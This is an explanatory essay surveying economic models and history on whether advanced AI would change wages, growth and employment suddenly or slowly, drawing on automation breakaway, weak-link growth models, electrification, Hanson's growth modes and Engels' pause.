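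Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) examines a similar endpoint. As Edhan and Hellman (2026) describe it in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, growing computing power allows machines to do more and more of the economically valuable work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Pay can still rise as that share falls. For example, if output per person rises from 100 to 10,000 while average pay rises from 60 to 100, labour's share falls from 60 to 1 per cent.

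### When more AI lowers pay

Edhan and Hellman treat AI as "artificial labour". It does the work of people, but its owners can buy more of it, as they can with machines. If the amount of artificial labour grows and everything else stays the same, the effect on workers' total income depends on the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour. Workers' income falls only if that elasticity is greater than

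1 ÷ capital's share of income

Capital here means ordinary buildings and equipment, without AI. The threshold is 3 if capital receives a third of all income, and 2.5 if it receives 40 per cent.

More artificial labour raises output, which increases demand for human work, but it also takes over some of that work. Because people and AI share the same buildings and equipment, output rises less than proportionally with labour. This crowding is stronger when capital's share of income is larger, so workers start to lose at a lower elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour.

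The effect on workers' income changes gradually around the threshold. If capital's share is one third and artificial labour earns 40 per cent of all labour income, human and artificial, then adding 10 per cent more artificial labour raises workers' income by about 0.7 per cent at an elasticity of 2 and lowers it by about 0.5 per cent at an elasticity of 5. At the threshold of exactly 3, it has no effect. In an economy that drifted across the threshold, wages would therefore level off before they began to fall.

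Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, also finds that better AI raises wages unless the elasticity is above a threshold, which in his model is well above standard estimates. This is a good reason to doubt that AI must lower wages, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because the estimates describe existing technology, which does only some of the tasks in most jobs. Employers might find it much easier to replace workers with AI that could do the whole job. The elasticity could therefore rise above the threshold as AI improves.

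### When automation pays for itself

Automation needs continual investment in data centres, robots and software. Part of the money comes from workers' savings, so automation that reduces wages can also reduce its own funding. Edhan and Hellman define automation breakaway as the point at which income from machines alone can finance further automation. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

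B = s_K × Y_K + s_Λ × Y_Λ − T ≥ 0

Y_K is the income from physical capital, and Y_Λ is the income from artificial labour. The owners save a fraction s_K of Y_K and a fraction s_Λ of Y_Λ. T is the investment needed to maintain existing equipment and AI and to keep extending automation at a required pace. B is what remains of the owners' savings after that investment, and it excludes workers' savings.

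The next table shows an invented economy before breakaway and two ways it might reach breakaway. Owners save 40 per cent of their income in every case.

| | Before | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Income from physical capital | 35 | 35 | 49 |
| Income from artificial labour | 15 | 30 | 31 |
| Wages | 50 | 35 | 60 |
| Owners' savings | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Required investment (T) | 24 | 25 | 30 |
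| Surplus (B) | −4 | +1 | +2 |

At the start, owners' savings fall short by 4, and workers' savings have to make up the difference. On path 1, the economy reaches breakaway without growth because income moves from workers to the owners of AI. On path 2, output grows enough for wages to rise as well. Breakaway describes a balance between saving and investment, so workers can end up richer or poorer. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can move an economy towards breakaway even while lowering its output, if enough income shifts to owners who save it.

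Breakaway may not last, either. In the simplest version of the model, automating further at the same pace costs five times as much when machines already do 90 per cent of tasks as when they do 50 per cent. Unless owners' savings keep up or the required pace slows, B turns negative again. Breakaway therefore has the threshold and feedback of a tipping point, but crossing the threshold does not guarantee that it lasts. This version also assumes that nobody ever reverses automation, so we cannot use it to judge whether a society could.

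Automation's effect on jobs may come late. Suppose each job consists of ten essential tasks, and an employer needs a person until machines can do all ten. If the automated tasks are scattered at random, about 65 per cent of jobs still need a person when machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks. When machines can do 99 per cent, fewer than 10 per cent of jobs do. Average pay in the surviving jobs may hold steady or even rise while workers' total earnings fall towards zero, so someone who looked only at the pay of people still in work could miss most of the change.

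Edhan and Hellman find that if relying on workers' savings has a cost, investors who expect wages to shrink may start relying on those savings less while the savings are still useful to them.

### When automation undermines itself

Automation can shrink an economy if the machines' owners save too little. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) shows that under certain conditions, smart machines leave everyone worse off in the long run. These losses occur even when the machines work as intended, because the machines replace people.

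Laurence Kotlikoff explains in Advisorpedia's *When Supply Outruns Demand* that this model follows people through their lives, whereas the standard task-based model has a single representative person. If that person loses wages but gains as much in profits, they can save as much as before. In a model with generations, young people earn wages and save for old age, while old people live on what they own. Automation moves income from the young to the old, and the old do not reinvest it in machines.

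A simplified example shows how this reduces output. An economy produces 100, of which young workers earn 60 and the old, who own the machines, earn 40. The young save a quarter of their pay, or 15, which provides the next generation's machines. A new technology then raises output to 110 but reduces wages to 44. Savings drop to 11, so the next generation has 27 per cent fewer machines. If output falls by roughly 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in the number of machines, it is about 91 in the next generation, 82 in the one after that and 69 in the long run, when wages are below 28.

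A government could prevent this. If it took 16 from the old owners each generation and gave it to young workers, the workers would again have 60 and save 15. Output would stay at 110, and the owners would keep 50, up from 40 before the new technology. Benzell and colleagues also find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline. However, each step in the example takes a generation. The first generation of owners would see only the gains, and the warning signs would appear in young people's savings rather than in output.

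Output can also fall because people spend less. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers an economy in which most people have no money to buy what machines produce and the owners already have everything they want. Firms then cut production and investment, and output falls even though the economy could produce more than ever. This outcome depends mainly on people's preferences, and it requires owners to run out of things to want before others run out of money. That condition is demanding, but a milder shift of income from people who spend to people who save could still reduce demand.

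These results conflict with Edhan and Hellman's mostly because the models make different assumptions about who saves. In the generational example, the old save nothing, so both saving terms in the breakaway condition are zero. Since T is positive, B is always negative and breakaway is impossible. If owners save 40 per cent of their income, the loss of workers' savings matters much less.

### A boom that leaves its machines behind

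In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) assumes that owners save more as they become wealthier. He draws on research showing that richer households spend a smaller share of additional wealth, which supports the idea that owners could finance automation by themselves. His model has two stable outcomes, one with little AI and one with a lot.

As owners of capital become richer, they save more, which lowers the long-run interest rate. The lower rate makes it worthwhile to keep more machines, which makes the owners richer still. This feedback would normally fade because each additional machine earns less than the one before. AI delays that by adding labour for ordinary equipment to work with, so the return on capital holds steady until AI reaches a limit, such as the supply of electricity or data.

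If investors value companies correctly from the start, the economy does not move to the outcome with more AI. A period of excessive optimism can move it there, because high share prices encourage firms to invest. According to Caballero, the shift lasts only if the optimism continues until the stock of capital passes a threshold. Share prices later fall, but the machines remain and are worth maintaining. If investors lose confidence before the threshold, the economy returns to where it began.

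This model comes closer than the others to a tipping point in the strict sense, because the investment remains after the optimism ends. A stock-market crash would not, then, show that the economic change was over. But the result depends on owners valuing wealth for its own sake. Observers also could not easily tell during a boom whether the economy had passed the threshold.

Workers earn higher wages in the economy with more AI, but a smaller share of income. In Caballero's equations, though, wages stay level while AI spreads. They rise again only when AI reaches its limit and new investment goes into ordinary equipment instead. Without that limit, wages would stay level however large the economy grew.

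### What makes a break sudden

The same technology can cause sudden or gradual change, depending on what is needed to build it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build AI. Some are specialists whom AI cannot replace, such as system architects, and others do work that AI can also do, such as routine coding. Once AI is productive enough, firms start to use it in place of replaceable workers. At a higher level of productivity, AI has displaced all of these workers from ordinary production. The change between these two levels is gradual because AI developers have to compete with other employers for a limited number of specialists.

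The size of the gap depends on how much specialist work AI requires. Suppose replaceable workers account for 30 per cent of costs in ordinary production and specialists for 20 per cent. If specialists make up half the cost of building AI, AI's productivity must rise by about 87 per cent between the first replacement and the last. If they make up a tenth, a rise of about 2.5 per cent is enough. If AI needs no specialists, all replaceable workers leave ordinary production at the same moment.

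In this model, a sudden switch hurts replaceable workers less than a gradual one. During the gradual transition, their wages fall even as output rises, while specialists' pay rises faster than output. In the sudden case, the displaced workers all move into building AI, and everyone's wages grow in line with output. This result assumes that people build the AI. If AI systems increasingly built their successors, the shortage of specialists would slow the transition less, and displaced workers might not find those jobs. Market power could still slow the transition, since Jackson and Kanik find that a monopolist would charge more for AI and so delay its spread.

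Economic models usually take the pace of AI progress as an input. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, applies one model to three possible paths of AI progress from 2026 to 2030. With modest progress, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and 0.1 points to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 per cent a year and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. At that rate of growth, output would rise by a third in just over two years, enough to offset the effect of the smaller share on workers' total income. But nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed.

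The model predicts unemployment because it includes the time displaced workers need to find jobs in other occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that most theories leave this time out and compare the economy before a change with the economy after everyone has adjusted. Such a model can therefore show wages rising smoothly even if many people are out of work in the years between.

Abrupt breaks appear in these models when many tasks or jobs become replaceable at about the same cost, when machines become able to do the last human task, or when automation outpaces investment. They can also appear when feedback gives the economy two stable outcomes. Growth and wages change more smoothly when some tasks remain much harder than others, capital grows fast enough to keep labour scarce, or AI depends on specialists who are in short supply. Change is also more gradual when firms and occupations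 reach their thresholds at different times, but a sharp fall in the price of computing could push many of them past their thresholds at once.

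## Why might the economy change slowly even with superhuman AI?

The strongest case against sudden economic change rests on two points, neither of which requires AI progress to stop. An AI system that outperforms every expert has no effect on the economy until somebody uses it, and even then it does only part of the work the economy needs.

### From a new model to a changed workplace

The best-known version of the first point is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. The word does not mean minor, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

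They separate several stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals then adopt the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt to them. In slides on the essay, Narayanan gives an example from software, in which the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who build simple apps with it are early adopters. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in invention does not produce a sudden change in organisations and laws.

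In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for nearly a year after the first release. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose the right model automatically. So use can lag far behind ability, but a better product can close the gap quickly. The last stage is harder to speed up. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay.

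They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so their essay is not about a world that has it. Much of their argument would still apply in such a world. A system that redesigns itself gets better at thinking, but that alone does not change a law, settle a dispute between agencies or persuade a hospital's insurers.

Their position on self-improvement has softened. In 2025 they said the thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, which they considered a distant prospect. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement, and that people should take this possibility seriously. In the same talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put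 everyone out of work. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he again expected the change to take decades, not months or years.

### Weak links

Second, the gains may be limited even after firms have adopted AI. *From AI boom to economic bust*, a column from Oxford in The Korea Times, estimates that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 per cent of the British and American economies, so doubling productivity in these sectors would raise total output by only 20 per cent. The increase would be smaller still if the rest of the economy could not easily use the extra goods and services.

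Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and that workers stay in their present jobs. Output then changes as it would for a job with five steps of an hour each. Doubling the speed of one step cuts the job from 5 hours to 4.5, so output rises by about 11 per cent. Even if a machine does that step instantly and at no cost, the job still takes 4 hours, so improving that step alone can't raise output by more than 25 per cent.

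The gain is larger if workers can change jobs. Once a fifth of the economy no longer needs workers, they can move to the other four-fifths and increase its staff by a quarter. That raises output by another 25 per cent, for a total gain of about 56 per cent (1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56). More than half of the possible gain therefore depends on people changing jobs, which may take years.

For other elasticities, Jones and Tonetti provide the formulas. If s is the share of the economy that becomes free and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

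(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

when workers stay where they are. When they move, and people had done all the tasks equally well, the exponent becomes 1 ÷ (1 − σ). The table shows the rise in output when one fifth of the economy becomes free.

| Elasticity between tasks | Workers stay | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 95% | 144% |

At an elasticity of one or more, the gain would be infinite, so the estimate matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily machinery replaces labour, which put an upper limit on how easily one task can replace another. The history of computing also suggests that the elasticity is low. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American business, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, has since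 fallen to 3 per cent. If computing could easily replace other tasks, businesses would presumably have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper.

The same formula gives small gains from AI. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would add about 2 per cent to output at an elasticity of 0.5, and less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that perfectly automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by 18 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3. This calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle, so it understates the gain if they find other work.

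That other work would be largely physical or personal. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) points out that machines would also have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers before they could take over the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Some of these tasks are hard for machines because of the limits of robots more than of intelligence, and a superhuman AI might help engineers remove those limits. Others depend on whether people would accept a machine doing them.

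### Seventy years of automation, projected forward

Weak links also help to explain why growth has been so steady while technology changed so much. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about 33 per cent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But most of the productivity growth came from moving more tasks to machines. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 and had only used better machines for the tasks already automated, at least 87 per cent of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

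These figures are less reliable than they look because no statistical office records the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti instead asked ChatGPT to list the tasks and estimate when each became automated. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. In one version, AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole. Growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and the equations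 give infinite income before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Neither version is a forecast. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, about twice the rate in the slow one. The March 2026 draft is marked as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post critical of the model, cites growth of 13 per cent by 2040 for the fast version. The result still matters to the argument about speed because, in the model, a feedback loop strong enough to produce explosive growth takes decades to do so even when every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have.

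Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with a number much like loop gain, which has the same threshold of one. They get 2.06 for the computer version and 0.95 for the business version. Because 0.95 is so close to one, growth in the business version would eventually settle at about 19 per cent a year, but it would approach that level extremely slowly.

The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar view about the near future without a formal model. In *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, he notes that North American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 per cent a year, even through inventions that transformed daily life. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. After 40 years, growth of 2.5 instead of 2 per cent makes an economy about 22 per cent larger, which is a big difference but hard to notice in any single year. Growth has indeed been this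 steady, but Cowen admits that he can't explain why, so it is hard to say whether AI could change the pattern.

### Forty years of dynamos

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in 1882. For nearly 40 years afterwards, electric dynamos barely showed up in productivity statistics, according to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*. Economist Brad DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* uses electrification as its main example of a technology whose gains came late, and cites economic historian Paul David's study of American manufacturing.

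David traced much of the delay to the layout of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter factories on a single floor. But that required new buildings and new habits, and it was expensive to abandon a factory that still made money with its old equipment.

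This kind of delay can make an industry change slowly even when each factory in it changes suddenly. Suppose a redesign raises a factory's output by 40 per cent, but owners redesign only when a building wears out, once every 40 years. In any year, one factory in 40 is redesigned, and average output rises by about 1 per cent of its original level.

Firms that use AI face a similar choice. An insurance company can give its staff an AI assistant in a week and still pass each claim through the same five departments. To gain much more, it might have to merge the departments, decide who is responsible for mistakes and get a regulator to agree. Office work will probably change faster than factories did with electricity, though, because offices have no drive shafts to remove and AI reaches customers over an internet connection they already have.

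### Adoption and output so far

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of its economic effect. In a 2025 interview discussed in *AI normal technology* (2025), Narayanan contrasted the claim that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI with his estimate that users relied on it for only about one hour per working week. If AI made that hour 30 per cent more productive, a user's output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 1 per cent. Narayanan concluded that technology adoption did not seem to be getting faster. His estimate is too old to show how intensively people used AI by late 2026.

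Software is a better place to look for rapid gains, because AI is good at coding and programmers adopted it early. A June 2026 column in The Irish Times reports an analysis by the journalist John Burn-Murdoch, who found that AI had increased the supply of apps without a matching rise in their use. Output had also risen more in the early stages of software development than in finished products. Weak links would produce this pattern. When code becomes easy to produce, the remaining limits are testing, choosing what to build, and users' time and attention. These limits may not last, since AI may get better at testing too, but the amount of code produced is a poor measure of economic gain.

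Radiology shows how a job can survive heavy use of AI. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. One hospital group can't represent a whole profession, and its demand for scans may have grown for other reasons. But its managers hired more radiologists even though they had the technology and the money to replace them.

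Economists' estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 calculation by Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, the lower rate would raise productivity by at most 1 per cent and the higher one by about 7 per cent. Both estimates came before the coding agents of 2026, and neither was meant to describe superhuman AI.

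### How the delays could shrink

AI could speed up its own adoption. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its systems into their work. Much of what the engineers do is connect databases, rewrite old programs and train staff, which a sufficiently capable AI could do for thousands of firms at once. This would greatly shorten the stages of adoption that depend on scarce technical skill, but would have less effect on those that require someone's consent. For example, an AI could prepare an application to a regulator overnight, but the regulator would still have to decide whether to approve it.

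A second reply is that old firms may not have to reorganise at all. A new company could use AI for everything from the start, much as a new factory could be built around small motors. If such a company began with 0.1 per cent of a market and doubled every year, it would have about half of the market after nine years, or after about four and a half if it doubled every six months. Both are far quicker than the spread of the dynamo, and competition would meanwhile put pressure on older firms. But new firms depend on the same weak links as old ones. An AI-run builder still needs electricians and planning permission, so this route is most plausible for work done entirely on computers.

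The most serious objection is that weak links can disappear one after another. At an elasticity of 0.3, making half of the economy free raises output by about 35 per cent. Making 90 per cent free raises output to 2.7 times its original level, 99 per cent to 7.2 times and 99.9 per cent to about 19 times, so most of the gain comes at the very end. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and find that growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor disagrees with them mainly about timing, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 because automation will come sooner than they assume. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) agrees that growth would speed up once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links, but considers this a reason to expect the large gains late.

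Jones and Tonetti ran the slow version of their model in three ways: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls towards 0.5 per cent in the second, but the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so slow growth now is little evidence of which future is coming. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. She concedes that they are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that effects which arrive gradually at first do not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies.

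Weak links limit the gains from improving one step more than they limit the losses from damaging it. In the five-step job, doubling the speed of one step raises output by 11 per cent, but halving it lowers output by 17 per cent, and if the step fails, nothing gets finished. Jones warns that someone could use AI that is superhuman at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack could cause sudden damage even if the economy takes decades to benefit from the same AI.

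## What do the agricultural and industrial revolutions show?

Steady growth of about 2 per cent a year, which makes a sudden AI boom look unlikely, is a recent pattern. For most of history, the world economy barely grew within a lifetime. Growth sped up greatly after people took up farming, and again after they built factories. Some researchers infer that it could speed up a third time, while others think they are reading too much into two events and very poor data.

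### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known version of the argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides two million years of world output into "growth modes", each with its own steady growth rate. The table shows his preferred division.

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years |
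| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson counts a mode as dominant only once it contributes more output than the old one. He thought the world was still in the middle of a slow transition, which would explain why output actually doubled about every 15 years.

Output doubled roughly 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and roughly 145 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson also counts the evolution of animal brains as an earlier period of growth, with a similar jump in growth rate between it and hunting. If the next jump were as large as one of these three, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

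This figure depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson's other version adds four growth modes together and fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. It puts the next doubling time between about 18 days and four years. Hanson also tested what each version would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the version he prefers predicted 22-fold. In the abstract of the paper's final version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

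In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson asked what could cause such a jump. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up a small part of a rich economy, so a breakthrough in one of them would not be enough. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, so he thought the most likely cause was a machine that could replace human labour. He expected this to come from computer copies of human brains rather than from the kind of AI companies have since built.

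Hanson calls the past transitions sudden because each took less time than the previous economy took to double. By that standard, a change that took several thousand years was sudden for hunters. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* places the lasting moves to settled life, farming, cities and states between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago, a span of about 500 generations. The next transition would have to take less than about 15 years to count as sudden in the same sense.

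### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

Another approach does without separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a single rule for the whole of history. Without the terms for depreciation and random shocks, it is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, which produces the hyperbolic growth described earlier. Economists have a simple explanation for why this might happen. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea without using it up.

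Roodman estimates from data going back to 10,000 BC that B is about 0.55. At that value, each doubling of the economy makes it grow about 46 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes about 32 per cent less time. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the rule held exactly after that, the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. The median date in Roodman's full model is 2047, partly because the model predicts faster growth than the world has had since 1960.

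Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output, which is impossible, as a sign that the model leaves out something important, such as the limited supply of energy or changes in what people save and spend. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources, and output soars and then falls to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and could collapse as well as boom. The data support this conclusion better than they support a forecast of explosive growth in 2047, which is a much stronger claim.

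Earlier curves of this kind have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In late 2026, world population was a little over 8 billion and growing by less than 1 per cent a year. The hyperbolic curve that best fit Hanson's data reached infinity in 2004.

### Two transitions and very poor data

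Any estimate of the size of the next jump rests on two economic transitions, or three if the evolution of brains counts, and on figures for periods when nobody recorded output or counted the world's population. Hanson admits in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data on hunting and early farming are "pretty poor".

Much of this research uses population estimates from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked into their source. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to show that this continued a trend thousands of years old. The data fit a one-off change at least as well. A one-off change would show that growth can jump,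 but not that another jump is due.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that weak data should make people less certain without favouring either view. He argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the figures are better, and that continuous acceleration is a simpler rule than a series of separate jumps. In his reply to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman noted that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Output would also eventually become infinite if the growth rate kept rising in proportion to any positive power of output. But Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be over.

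Roodman's own tests support this concession. When he fitted his model only to earlier data, growth in the first century of the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted, and growth since 1960 was slower. Changing the uncertain ancient figures moves his median date by only a few years, so the greater problem is that growth in recent decades, when the data are good, hasn't followed the curve.

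### Why growth stopped accelerating

Steady growth looks explosive on a chart with a linear scale if it lasts long enough. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* argues that radical change may be near, using a chart of world output over two thousand years that looks almost flat and then rises steeply. A reader pointed out that on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth makes a straight line, the line since 1950 is nearly straight.

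The most convincing explanation for the slowdown is that richer families began to have fewer children. This broke the feedback loop of farming economies, in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. In the United States, annual population growth fell from 2.9 per cent in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that models in which ideas get harder to find need a growing population just to keep growth steady. They therefore don't predict any acceleration since 1880, but they do predict faster and faster growth if higher output again leads to more people.

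AI could restore the loop without more births. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that limits on human fertility might matter less if machines could do human work. Higher output could then pay for more AI researchers. This possibility weakens the slowdown as evidence against an AI boom. But we can't learn from the historical record whether AI researchers would be as useful as extra people were.

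### A revolution at about 1 per cent a year

The Industrial Revolution was also less abrupt for the people who lived through it than the name suggests. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered earlier estimates of British growth. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) relies largely on their figures for output and on the historian Charles Feinstein's for wages. The last column of the table shows how long output per worker would take to double at each rate.

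| Period | Output per worker, yearly growth | Real wages, yearly growth | Years for output per worker to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% | 267 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% | 110 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% | 62 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% | 68 |

Over a working life from 1780 to 1820, output per worker rose by only about a fifth. Some industries changed much faster, but they had a limited effect on the average. An industry that makes up 5 per cent of the economy and grows by 8 per cent a year adds only 0.4 percentage points to national growth. Some historians go further than Crafts and Harley and date the start of modern growth in Britain more than two centuries earlier than usual.

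The Industrial Revolution is therefore a poor precedent for an economy that changes within a few years. It is better evidence that the growth rate can shift permanently without an obvious break in any single decade. This does not refute Hanson, who compares growth rates over thousands of years.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels's 1845 account of the English working class described growing industrial wealth alongside great poverty. Allen uses the term "Engels' pause" for the period when output per worker grew but wages hardly did. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages (what pay can buy) by 12 per cent. If wages had kept up, they would have been about 30 per cent higher by 1840. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and wages by 123 per cent. From 1780 to 1900, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold. Workers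 therefore received most of the gain eventually, but most of those who worked during the pause had died by then.

Allen explains the pause with a model in which new technology increases the demand for capital. Profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about half. Owners saved part of their profits and invested it in more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages began to rise with productivity.

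This resembles the race between automation and investment in Korinek and Suh's model, except that British wages stalled instead of collapsing. The recovery also depended on mills needing people to run them, so the end of Engels' pause gives little reason to expect that wages would recover under full automation.

Other historians explain the stagnation by bad luck and bad policy. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen considers these factors incidental because his model reproduces the pattern without them. His result shows that a pause could happen without these factors, but they may still have contributed to this one.

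Gregory Clark disputes that the pause happened. He estimates that wages grew faster than Feinstein thought and that output grew more slowly than Crafts and Harley thought. On his estimates, workers gained more than owners did. Allen finds neither estimate convincing.

Crafts himself raises a newer challenge in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022). He agrees that workers' purchasing power rose more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true because workers don't buy the same things they make. Suppose a mill's output per worker doubles, the price of its cloth halves and pay stays the same. Wages are still the same share of the mill's sales, and they now buy twice as much cloth. But if the price of bread hasn't changed, a family that spends most of its income on food is hardly better off.

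The two explanations suggest different remedies. If Allen is right, new technology moved income from workers to owners, and to prevent this a government would have to redistribute profits or speed up investment. If Crafts is right, cheaper food and faster technical progress would have helped workers more. Real wages grew slowly whichever explanation is right.

The wage stagnation of the Industrial Revolution may not have been unique. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, covers four centuries in Britain and the United States and finds two periods when output per worker grew while average real wages stayed flat and wages became more unequal. The first was 1770 to 1840, and the second began in the 1970s with the move from manufacturing to services. Wages rose for more than a century in between, so technical progress does not always affect pay in the same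 way.

### Inspectors, votes and schools

Laws changed more slowly than factories did. The table counts from 1771, when Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire.

| Change | Year | Years after Cromford |
|---|---|---|
| First government factory inspectors | 1833 | 62 |
| Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | 1847 | 76 |
| Vote for many working men in towns | 1867 | 96 |
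| Compulsory schooling throughout England and Wales | 1880 | 109 |
| Vote for nearly all men and many women | 1918 | 147 |

Parliament had already limited the working hours of mill apprentices in 1802, but it left enforcement to visitors appointed by local magistrates, and many mills ignored the law. The law of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and provided four inspectors for the whole country.

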